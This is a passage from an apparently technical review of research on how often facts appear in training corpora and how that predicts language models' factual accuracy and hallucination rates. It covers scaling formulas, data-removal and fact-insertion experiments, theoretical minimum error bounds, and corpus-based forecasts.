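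| Topic | Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Mobile banking | 18,000 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A tenfold increase in model size adds 1.48 to the sum, and a tenfold increase in works on the topic adds 0.46. By this formula, a tenfold increase in model size offsets a more than 1,000-fold decrease in works on the topic.

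The formula explains 59.9% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone accounts for 42.1 percentage points of this, and topic frequency adds 17.8. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32 and Qwen3 8B had 0.05, though the formula makes the same predictions for both.

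DeepSeek V4 Pro was not one of the 16 models used to fit the formula, so it provides a small test of the formula's predictions. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. The formula predicts 0.91 for climate change, close to the model's score of 0.90, but it predicts 0.56 for school dropout prevention in rural areas, where the model scored only 0.43. Each score is based on at most ten references.

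Smith and colleagues used the formula to estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far below the 10^18 parameters extrapolated from BLOOM. The two tests are very different, because a model asked for references can choose the best-known papers on an obscure topic, while a quiz question requires one particular fact.

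The proxy is crude, since a search for "energy" finds 8.6 million works, many of which probably have little to do with energy supply, the subject of the other topics in its group. A topic with only 32 works offers few relevant papers to name, so a low score may partly reflect a lack of good answers. When the researchers gave partly relevant references full marks, the fit was almost as good (R² = 0.594), which suggests that strict marking for relevance doesn't explain the result. References are only one kind of fact, and how often they appear in the corpora is unknown.

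Matthew Smith, the paper's first author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors ran the comparison with human reviewers and left out his ratings. In 301 ratings, SourceVerify never accepted an invented reference, but it failed to confirm 17 real ones, all of which contained some error. If it fails to confirm real references more often when the papers are obscure, the effect of topic frequency will look stronger than it is.

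The references also allow a check that doesn't depend on the topic counts. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. If papers with more citations appear more often in the corpus, the larger model can recall papers that appear less often.

### The strongest models

In 2023, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered only 46% of questions about the most popular entities in their test, and an even smaller share about rarer ones. Newer models do so well on common facts that there is less variation in accuracy for counts to predict among those facts.

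Smith and colleagues found that quality rose with topic frequency for 37 of the 38 models they tested, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model, the correlation was only 0.02. They attribute this to a ceiling effect, because the model's average quality was 0.85 and most topics had little room to differ. A ceiling effect can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 3 had a correlation of −0.04 and an average quality of only 0.69.

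The choice of topics may matter more. Only three of the 24 topics have fewer than 1,000 works, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on the rarest of them. A test made up mostly of well-covered topics can't show whether a strong model still struggles with rare facts.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) designed *HalluHard* to test models on less familiar material. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research, medicine and programming, and another model generates the follow-up questions in each conversation. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. Outside programming, the model must cite a source for each factual claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it.

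These rates are high for what was a leading model. Fan and colleagues contrast them with a rate of about 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, without web search, on LongFact, a benchmark of well-documented topics. But besides covering rarer material, *HalluHard* involves longer conversations and requires exact citations, and a model can know a fact without remembering which paper reported it. The results date from February 2026, and newer models may do better. The fairest comparison would be between the little-cited and the much-cited papers, with the same model and rules.

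### Removing text from the corpus

Accuracy could correlate with counts even if the counts don't cause it. Questions about rare facts might be harder for other reasons. Famous facts also tend to have better sources, more varied wording and more related information from which a model could work out the answer.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* tests whether questions about rare facts are harder to understand. The people who labelled Natural Questions were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate. When the researchers gave GPT-Neo models the paragraph containing the answer, they also did better on the rarer questions. Rare questions are therefore no harder to understand. But the people had the relevant text in front of them too, so the comparison doesn't rule out that rare facts are harder to remember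 for some reason other than their low document counts.

To test causation directly, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4 and another on C4 with some documents removed. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold range of relevant-document counts, such as 10 to 100, and removed every document relevant to any of those questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two models differed little on questions that had few.

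The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers report results only for the questions whose documents they deleted, so we can't tell how much of the loss was general. The small loss on rare facts isn't evidence that the general loss was small, because the first model already got most of those facts wrong. Even so, a somewhat shorter training run is unlikely to explain a large drop on well-known facts. A more serious problem is that deleting every document that mentions both Dante and Florence also deletes much of the corpus's other information about Dante's life. The experiment shows that the documents matter, but it can't separate the effect of mentions of the fact from the effect of the surrounding text.

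In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to build models that lacked biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on such subjects. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. To keep training equal at 550 billion tokens per model, they repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models.

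The unfiltered model correctly answered about half of the multiple-choice questions on biological threats, where guessing would get a quarter right. The filtered models showed little of this knowledge, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. They could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so they understood the questions and lacked only the facts. Further training on up to 300 million tokens about the subject did not undo most of the effect of filtering.

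The unchanged results on other subjects provide the comparison that the C4 experiment lacked. But O'Brien and colleagues removed a whole field, including its vocabulary and background, and didn't count mentions of each fact. Their results therefore show the effect of removing nearly all the text on a subject, but provide little evidence of how accuracy differs between facts mentioned ten times and facts mentioned 100 times.

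### Adding invented facts

An invented fact has no mentions in the corpus until someone adds them. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to help write passages about imaginary subjects, such as a government of Mars. They resumed training OLMo models from saved checkpoints and inserted the passages among the ordinary training text. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time.

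After each exposure, the model gave a higher probability to the words that completed the fact. The probability then declined as training continued on other text, until the next exposure raised it again. To measure the decline, the researchers defined the share of the gain that survives t steps after its peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)) / (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before))

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of the missing words. R falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of t, so it drops about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. Late checkpoints gained no more than early ones.

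Chang and colleagues compared results for the same facts before and after exposure, so neither fame nor the difficulty of the question can explain the gains. This is the cleanest evidence that mentions themselves cause learning. However, it covers only small changes in probability after at most ten exposures, and doesn't show how many exposures a model needs to answer correctly.

The decline led the researchers to propose a "learnability threshold", below which a fact comes up so seldom that the model loses what it gained from one mention before it sees the next, and so never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They didn't test this hypothesis by varying the gaps between mentions. If the hypothesis is right, the spacing of mentions matters as well as their number. Fifty mentions might be enough in a small corpus but too few in one a hundred times larger, and a count from The Pile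 would mean something different from the same count in OLMo 2's corpus.

### Building the whole corpus

Writing every fact in the corpus gives the most complete control over how often each one appears. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters only on fact triples from Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts. Each triple appeared once in every pass through the data, so the number of passes was also the number of mentions.

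Models needed 20 or more passes over the data to bring errors close to the lowest level possible for their size. More passes also mean more training in general, but performance on facts left out of the data eventually got worse as passes increased, so the models were memorising the triples and not just improving overall.

The largest model Hron and colleagues trained still got about 5% of its roughly 6.5 million training triples wrong after the longest training. Always taking the most probable answer lowered this to about 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the valid answers when a question had several, such as the tracks on an album. All the triples had the same count, so counts could not have predicted which ones the model would miss. Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise wrong answers from the models' outputs or internal states. The larger and better-trained the model,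 the harder its remaining errors were to detect.

The researchers then trained models of the same size on ten times as many triples, with the same number of passes. Each fact was mentioned as often as before, but the models made more errors because they had more to memorise with the same capacity. The effect may be weaker in natural text, which repeats many facts and has patterns that carry over from one sentence to the next.

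Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a model can store. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. No person was more famous than another, and almost every attribute was random, so a model could not infer a person's university from their birthplace. A birth date had 67,200 possible values, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. With the person's name and other attributes, each biography contains about 53 bits.

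With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, enough for a model with 100 million parameters to hold nearly four million biographies. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter, enough for just under two million biographies. The questions were equally difficult, and more exposures still meant more stored facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the biographies with junk text that contained nothing worth remembering. When junk made up seven of every eight tokens, a model that saw each biography 100 times stored about 20 times less knowledge than it did without junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less than after 100 exposures in the clean corpus. Putting the same special marker in front of every biography cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of two, apparently because the model learned to recognise which text was worth storing.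 A fact can therefore appear equally often in two corpora, yet models trained on them can differ greatly in how accurately they recall it, so a threshold such as 1,024 mentions may not carry over from a corpus of pure Wikipedia to one drawn from the whole web.

### Repetition or variety

In ordinary text, a fact that is mentioned more often usually also appears in more wordings. A correlation between accuracy and the number of mentions could therefore partly reflect the variety of wordings.

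An earlier paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), compares models trained on one biography of each person with models trained on five versions that differed in wording and sentence order. After pretraining, the researchers taught the models to answer questions about some of the people and tested them on the others. Accuracy was 9.7% with one version and 96.6% with five. When the pretraining data also included questions and answers about some of the people, accuracy with one version rose to over 85%. A model that has seen only one wording of a text can therefore reproduce it but fail to answer questions about it, unless it saw similar questions during pretraining.

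Chang and colleagues found that varying the wording made much less difference. Word-for-word repetition raised the probability of the right words more at first than paraphrases did, but the gain faded faster, and the two ended up at a similar level. They measured sentence completion after ten exposures, whereas the biography experiment tested question answering, so the results don't conflict. None of these experiments varied repetition and wording separately for real facts in a web-scale corpus. The C4 experiment removed both at once, so it can't show how much of the advantage of well-known facts comes from repetition and how much from varied wording.

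## How often must a model err on facts it has seen only once?

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, the minimum rate at which a language model states falsehoods is close to the singleton rate. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training corpus divided by the total number of mentions of facts.

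The theorem uses singletons, the facts that appear only once in the corpus, to estimate how much the corpus leaves out. The unavoidable errors concern the missing facts, so a model could remember every singleton and still err at the minimum rate.

### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

Alan Turing devised the estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a tiny corpus mentions birthdays ten times:

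| Person | Birthday | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 14 March | 4 |
| Marie Curie | 7 November | 3 |
| Ana Ruiz (invented) | 2 May | 1 |
| Tom Okafor (invented) | 19 August | 1 |
| Ingrid Dahl (invented) | 30 January | 1 |

Three birthdays appear once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 3/10. An eleventh mention from the same source would have about a 30% chance of giving a birthday that isn't on the list. To see why, we can remove each mention in turn and look for its birthday among the other nine. We would still find Einstein's and Curie's birthdays, but not the other three. Three of the ten mentions are therefore new relative to the rest, and the next one should be new about as often. Ten mentions are too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of mentions.

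The singleton rate is the share of all mentions that are of something mentioned only once. Three of the five people on the list (60%) appear once, but they account for three of the ten mentions, so the singleton rate is 30%. In the invented film corpus described earlier, about a third of the million films appear exactly once, yet they account for only 2.3% of the 14.4 million mentions. The singleton rate is a forecast about the next mention, which will probably be of a famous film. A test with one question for each film would be much harder.

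### The theorem

Kalai and Vempala treat a language model as a source of statements, with no prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ,

h ≥ s − c − 3f/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

Here h is the share of the model's statements that are false, s is the singleton rate, c is the model's miscalibration, and n is the number of training documents. The ratio of true statements to false ones is at most f.

One of their examples is trivia about who ate what, where and when. Suppose half of the mentions are singletons, there is one true statement for every million false ones, and the corpus has a million documents. At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.006, so the share of the model's statements about meals that are false must be at least 49% minus its miscalibration. The formula gives a much weaker bound for birthdays, which have only 364 false dates for each true one. At the same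 confidence level, the term 3f/δ is 0.82, so the bound is useless unless more than 82% of mentions are singletons.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Kalai and Vempala adapt this idea to language models by sorting all possible statements into groups that the model is about equally likely to generate. The model is calibrated if it generates statements from each group as often as they appear in text from the same source as the corpus. Miscalibration is half the sum of the gaps between these two rates across all groups, ranging from 0 to 1.

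A model that is calibrated in this sense can still generate many falsehoods. Suppose it generates each of 1,000 statements 0.01% of the time, or 10% of the time in total. It is calibrated on this group if the 1,000 statements together also make up 10% of the source's text. But if only 30 of them are true, and those 30 make up the whole 10%, the model generates the 970 false ones 9.7% of the time.

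The proof also requires idealised training data. Each document contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, and the documents are drawn independently from an unchanging source. False statements must greatly outnumber true ones. Most importantly, the facts must be arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the corpus makes one unseen statement more likely to be true, or more frequent, than another. A stranger's birthday is roughly arbitrary, but the inequality 572 < 120,523 isn't, because a model can learn the rule behind it. Falsehoods in the training text would probably cause more errors, but Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that other features of real text, such as documents with several facts, might lower the minimum error rate.

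Given these conditions, the argument is short. Suppose the singleton rate is 20%:

1. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of new mentions from the source would state facts that the corpus lacks.
2. A calibrated model matches the source's rates, so it must also generate unseen statements about 20% of the time. A group that mixes seen and unseen statements could shift some of this probability to the seen ones, but unseen statements are so numerous that the shift is tiny.
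3. Almost all unseen statements are false, and the model has no basis for picking out the true ones. Nearly all of the 20% is therefore false.

A model that only repeats statements from its corpus never hallucinates, but it generates unseen statements 0% of the time instead of 20%. Its miscalibration is therefore at least 20%, which lowers the minimum error rate to zero. Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose error rate is at most the singleton rate, which shows that their minimum cannot be raised much in general.

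The theorem applies separately to each type of fact, and for some types the minimum error rate is low. Kalai and Vempala expect few singletons among references to articles, because even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV and in several indexes. The false references that Smith and colleagues collected therefore probably have other causes, such as limited capacity. Models also make errors about facts that are in their corpus, so actual error rates can be far above the minimum.

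### Questions and "I don't know"

People mostly ask models questions, and a model can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to cover both. They start from a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given answer is valid. The test for this task consists half of valid answers from the training text and half of errors chosen at random. Any language model can take the test. An answer counts as "valid" if the model would give it with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

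error rate ≥ 2 × (share misclassified) − V/E − d

V is the number of valid answers, and d is a simpler measure of miscalibration, the difference between how often answers above the threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test and valid answers the other half. An error above the threshold adds more than 1/E to the model's error rate but only 1/(2E) to the share misclassified. A valid answer below the threshold adds half its frequency in the training text to that share. A calibrated model gives answers below the threshold about as often as the text does. At most V/E of the model's answers can be both valid and below the threshold, so the rest of its answers below the threshold must be errors.

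The formula connects hallucination to the difficulty of telling true from false. Models can recognise most misspellings, so the formula allows them to spell almost perfectly. For birthdays that the corpus never mentions, a model can do no better than chance at telling correct dates from incorrect ones. It misclassifies about half, which the formula doubles to an error rate of nearly 100%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, and recurring regularities such as grammar, which don't.

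For arbitrary facts, the 2025 paper gives a new version of the singleton theorem. With 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d

N is the number of training examples, and s is now the share of them whose question gets a real answer exactly once in the corpus. This version works for birthdays because 2/364 is only 0.005. Kalai and colleagues summarise it by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least 20% wrong after pretraining. That summary leaves out the correction terms. With them included, the minimum is 18.9% minus the model's miscalibration for a billion training examples, and only 7.7% minus miscalibration for a million.

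The training text may answer some questions with "I don't know", and a calibrated model gives that answer about as often as the text does. A model that always declined to answer would make no errors, but it would no longer match the text. Pretraining tends to make models match the text, because when a model gives some group of answers too much probability, scaling that probability down improves its predictions. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But an exam with four options is a weak test of calibration over all possible statements, which Kalai and Vempala say may be infeasible to measure.

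The minimum therefore applies to models just after pretraining. Later training can teach a model to decline when it is unsure, which is why OpenAI stresses in *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the research, that hallucinations are not inevitable. Yet many models still guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

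*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing always beats declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t at 0.9, each error loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average and should decline, while one that is 95% sure would average 0.5 and should answer.

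The incentive clearly exists, but it is less certain how much of the problem it explains, because the 2025 paper doesn't compare models trained under the two scoring rules.

### Testing the theorem

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate. They started with film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each record a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, so that most records had few copies and a few had very many. By changing the distribution's shape, they could set the singleton rate anywhere from near 0% to near 100%. They then trained a bigram model on 10,000 records sampled with replacement. A bigram model chooses each entry using only the one before it, so it can easily join the start of one film's record to the end of another's.

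As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records among those the model generated rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the error rate could stay below the singleton rate without contradicting the theorem. At a singleton rate of 100%, someone who assumed perfect calibration would have predicted an error rate of 100%, about twice the actual rate. Miao and Kearns tried to treat the inequality as an equation with fixed coefficients, but the coefficients changed with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

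They next fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again led to fewer hallucinations, and the models learned faster. But with the number of training examples fixed, a lower singleton rate also means fewer distinct people and more repetition of each, so the experiment can't separate the effect of missing facts from the known benefit of repetition.

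Miao and Kearns also tested whether deliberate miscalibration reduces hallucination, as the theorem allows. They kept the original sample and its singleton rate of about 28%, but repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. In T5-Small, the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, but repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8% to 10%.

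Miao and Kearns attribute the improvement to overconfidence. The model generates the repeated biographies more often and uncertain ones less often. That lowers the share of falsehoods when the model can write about anyone, but it helps little when a user asks about a particular person. When they prompted T5-Small for specific facts, its accuracy stayed about level after the repetition began, whereas it kept improving slowly in ordinary training. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

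### Models that say something new

A model can avoid the minimum by being miscalibrated, but only in some ways. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identify what matters as the innovation rate, the probability that a model generates a statement absent from its training corpus. If the corpus contains only truths, every hallucination is an innovation. They prove that the reverse nearly holds as well. With probability at least 1 − δ,

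h ≥ i × (1 − K/(δU))

where i is the innovation rate, K is the largest possible number of facts and U is the number of unseen statements. Suppose there are a million facts and a trillion unseen statements. At 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of what the model generates beyond its corpus is false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

This result also needs weaker assumptions. Unseen statements must be equally likely to be true, but they need not have the same expected frequency. Without equal expected frequencies, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the corpus grows and eventually rules out no hallucination rate. Das and Srivastava show that no amount of data can eliminate hallucination as long as the model still produces statements that aren't in its corpus.

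The new bound is less useful for forecasting from the corpus alone, because measuring innovation requires running the model. Das and Srivastava can convert it into a bound based on missing facts, but the conversion divides the missing share by K + 1. With a million facts, a missing share of 20% guarantees an error rate of only 0.00002%, before subtracting miscalibration and another small term.

Their experiments are also small. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, with each model choosing the next word from the previous one to six words. People and language models then judged whether each generated text could be a review. The share of failures closely tracked the innovation rate. This test mostly measures whether the text is coherent. A modern model can write a new sentence that is true by rewording a fact or drawing a conclusion, so a useful measure would have to detect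 new claims, not just new sentences.

Some of a model's new claims are true because the facts aren't arbitrary. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, fine-tuned two open-weight models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. A singleton here was a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appeared in only one training example. The more singletons the training set had, the more often the models found the right formula for a material they hadn't seen, even when the number of distinct combinations stayed the same. Hallucinations also rose in a test on unseen materials from the same database release.

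Chemistry has patterns that make some unseen formulas more plausible than others, so some of the new formulas a model generates are correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that the ratio of falsehoods to these discoveries depends on the chance that a plausible guess is true. If no guess has more than a 50% chance, a model should be expected to produce at least one falsehood for every discovery. For facts that follow patterns like these, the singleton rate overstates how often a model must err.

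### What the minimum can forecast

A developer could apply the theorem before training by choosing a class of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, and counting how often the corpus states each one. The developer would have to rely on co-occurrence counts, with all their errors, and duplicates could distort the singleton rate. If 500 websites reproduce the only obituary that gives someone's birthday, the birthday no longer counts as a singleton, although it has only one independent source. The singleton rate would then understate how much is missing. Miao and Kearns used small datasets, as did Das and Srivastava, so their results don't show how well the rate predicts errors for real facts in a web-scale corpus.

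Even a perfect count of the facts seen once would give only a minimum error rate for the whole class, after subtracting a miscalibration term that the developer would have to assume is small. That minimum would apply when questions come up as often as the facts do in the source, and users who ask more often about obscure people would see more errors. It couldn't be used to predict which birthdays the model will get wrong, because the proof treats all unseen facts in a class as equally uncertain.

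The minimum also doesn't carry over to a finished product that declines some questions or searches for answers. A model that declines where its training text would have contained an answer is less calibrated, which lowers the minimum. For systems that search, Das and Srivastava suggest treating retrievable documents as part of the corpus. A birthday missing from the training text would then count as seen if it appears on a page the system can retrieve.

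## Can errors be forecast before training, or one question at a time?

Statistics from a training corpus predict a model's average accuracy on groups of similar facts fairly well, but are much less accurate for single facts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling*, came closest to a forecast that a developer could make before training. Their formula uses only corpus counts and the model's planned size. The paper is a later version of *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* and covers many more models.

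### Allowing for common names

A co-occurrence count ignores how common each name is on its own. Jiang and colleagues expect a model to learn NVIDIA's home city more easily than Apple's, even if each company appears equally often with its city. "NVIDIA" is the more distinctive name, while "Apple" appears in so many contexts that Cupertino, its home city, is only one of very many words that go with it.

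Their measure of this is based on mutual information:

I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log₂( P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o)) )

P(s) is the share of documents that mention the subject, P(o) is the share that mention the object, and P(s, o) is the share that mention both. The fraction in the brackets is how many times more often the two names appear together than they would by chance. The standard definition of mutual information also has terms for documents that mention only one of the names or neither, but Jiang and colleagues leave them out.

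They then take the logarithm of I, because its values are spread very unevenly, and rescale it so that −30 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1. Finally, they bring in model size:

SMI = Norm(log₂ I)^(1 + 1/Φ)

SMI stands for size-dependent mutual information, and Φ is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent is 2 for a model with one billion parameters and 1.1 for one with ten billion. The rescaled value is below 1, so a larger exponent makes the result smaller. The table applies the formula to invented counts for a corpus of 100 million documents.

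| | Apple | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention the company | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Documents that mention its home city | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Documents that mention both | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Documents expected to mention both by chance | 1,000 | 100 |
| I | 0.00033 | 0.00066 |
| log₂ I | −11.6 | −10.6 |
| Rescaled | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| SMI, 1 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| SMI, 10 billion parameters | 0.59 | 0.62 |

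NVIDIA's name is ten times rarer, but this only doubles I, because its rarity affects only the logarithm. Apple would reach the same value if it appeared with Cupertino in about 16,400 documents instead of 10,000. The co-occurrence count therefore still has far more influence than distinctiveness.

One of the paper's own examples shows the effect of this. Csepel SC, a Hungarian sports club, appears in only 398 passages, 172 of which also mention Budapest, and the model names Budapest as the club's home 66% of the time. Paris and Europe appear together in 3.8 million passages, but the model completes "Paris is located in" with "Europe" 4% of the time, probably because it tends to answer "France". Jiang and colleagues present these cases as evidence that distinctiveness matters. But in a corpus of a billion passages, the formula's value, I, would be about 3,800 times higher for Paris and Europe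 than for the sports club, so the formula ranks the two cases in the wrong order. The Paris question is also a poor test, since "France" is a correct answer too.

Computing I, like counting co-occurrences, requires knowing the object, so a developer with a list of facts can use it, but a live system that has only the question can't.

### Accurate for groups, inaccurate for single facts

Jiang and colleagues tested the formula on 12,671 facts of 15 types, such as birthplaces and headquarters. They used 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters, including three they trained themselves. Counting the names in the corpora took three days on 100 processors, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a large model. For each fact, they asked every model 20 wordings of the question, 20 times each. A model's accuracy on a fact was the share of its 400 answers that contained the right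 object.

The researchers then grouped facts with similar scores, averaged the accuracy in each group and fitted a straight line to the averages. R² measures how well the line fits these averages. They also calculated the mean squared error for single facts. The last two columns below show its square root, which is the typical miss.

| Model | R² for groups, co-occurrence | R² for groups, SMI | Typical miss for one fact, co-occurrence | Typical miss for one fact, SMI |
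|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 0.24 | 0.50 | 26 points | 26 points |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.57 | 0.84 | 29 points | 27 points |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.63 | 0.87 | 30 points | 28 points |
| Pythia 12B | 0.60 | 0.86 | 30 points | 27 points |
| BLOOM 176B | 0.64 | 0.76 | 27 points | 25 points |

SMI is a large improvement over co-occurrence for groups of facts, but a small one for single facts. With Pythia 12B, it cuts the unexplained variation across groups from 40% to 14%, while the typical error on a single fact falls only from 30 percentage points to 27. Jiang and colleagues write that SMI beats co-occurrence on both measures for every model, but its error on single facts is slightly higher than co-occurrence's for Pythia's 14-million and 70-million-parameter versions.

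The paper's first version showed the same contrast between groups and single facts. It used 1.5 trillion tokens of training text, 12,468 facts and models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. For groups, R² was 0.68 to 0.75 with co-occurrence counts and 0.84 to 0.86 with SMI. The mean squared error for single facts was 0.046 to 0.056, a typical miss of about 22 points.

The invented film questions described earlier showed a similar drop, from an R² of 0.90 for groups to 0.18 for single questions. Some of that drop could have been chance, because the model answered each question only once. Chance matters much less here, because each fact's accuracy is averaged over 400 answers. Most of the prediction error therefore probably comes from real differences between facts with similar counts, such as how guessable the answer is or how clearly the documents state it.

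Predicting what a user will see is even harder than these errors suggest. A user asks once, in one wording, and gets an answer that is either right or wrong. The wording alone can matter a good deal. On birthplaces, the researchers' own 13-billion-parameter model was right 28% of the time when they asked for a person's "starting point" and 19% when they asked where the person's "birth took place", although the corpus counts are the same for both wordings.

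### Was anything predicted in advance?

SMI can be calculated before training, but converting an SMI of 0.6 into an accuracy requires the slope and height of a fitted line, and Jiang and colleagues fitted that line to the scores of models that had already been trained. They didn't test whether a line fitted to one model works for the next. Overfitting is a smaller concern, because a straight line has only two adjustable numbers and they had thousands of facts.

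The researchers' results suggest that a line fitted to one model often wouldn't predict another model's accuracy. At the highest SMI, the estimated accuracy is 64% for BLOOM 176B, 73% for GPT-NeoX 20B, 75% for Pythia 12B and 77% for the researchers' own 13-billion-parameter model. A developer who fitted the line to Pythia 12B and applied it to BLOOM would have overestimated BLOOM's accuracy on its best-covered facts by 11 percentage points. One likely reason is that BLOOM learned from text in 46 languages, while the counts cover only the English part of its corpus.

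Jiang and colleagues interpret these figures as an upper limit of about 80% on what a model can retain from pretraining. That seems too strong, because the limit may reflect the test as much as the models' memory. Some questions were oddly worded, such as one asking for the place where someone's "cradle was", and the models generated their answers partly at random.

The formula also does not capture the effect of model size well. For the invented Apple example, SMI rises by about 0.21 between one and ten billion parameters but by less than 0.03 between ten and 100 billion. But Jiang and colleagues found that average accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, and no single straight line relating SMI to accuracy could reproduce that steady rise. Smith and colleagues' formula for scholarly references does not limit the effect of size in this way, although it was also fitted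 to models that had already been trained.

Within one model, size is the same for every fact, so the exponent only changes the shape of the curve. This improves the fit for small models but barely affects it for large ones. Removing the exponent lowers R² from 0.496 to 0.375 for Pythia 14M, but only from 0.858 to 0.853 for Pythia 12B. A high R² for one large model is therefore almost no evidence that the formula captures the effect of size.

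The fit for small models also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Jiang and colleagues measured the size of the BLOOM models in five different units, and R² for the smallest model ranged from 0.34 to 0.62. Their main results match the unit that worked best overall. The paper labels that unit ten billion parameters but elsewhere gives the default as one billion, so one of the labels may be wrong. A developer making a real forecast would have to choose the unit before seeing any scores.

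OpenAI registered a prediction of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a programming test, before training finished, according to its technical report, which Jiang and colleagues cite. The report gives few details of the method, and the prediction was about code rather than facts. Jiang and colleagues could have run a similar test with the three models they trained, by fitting a line to existing models and writing down the expected accuracy for each group of facts before training the new ones. Instead, they report an after-the-fact fit for their own models, as they do for everyone else's.

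### Counts against the model's own confidence

Once a model is trained, signals from the model itself can help predict its errors, as corpus counts can. Zhang and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons. They asked RedPajama-INCITE models questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without supporting documents, and from CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. To predict whether each answer was a hallucination, they used counts of word sequences in the training corpus and the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

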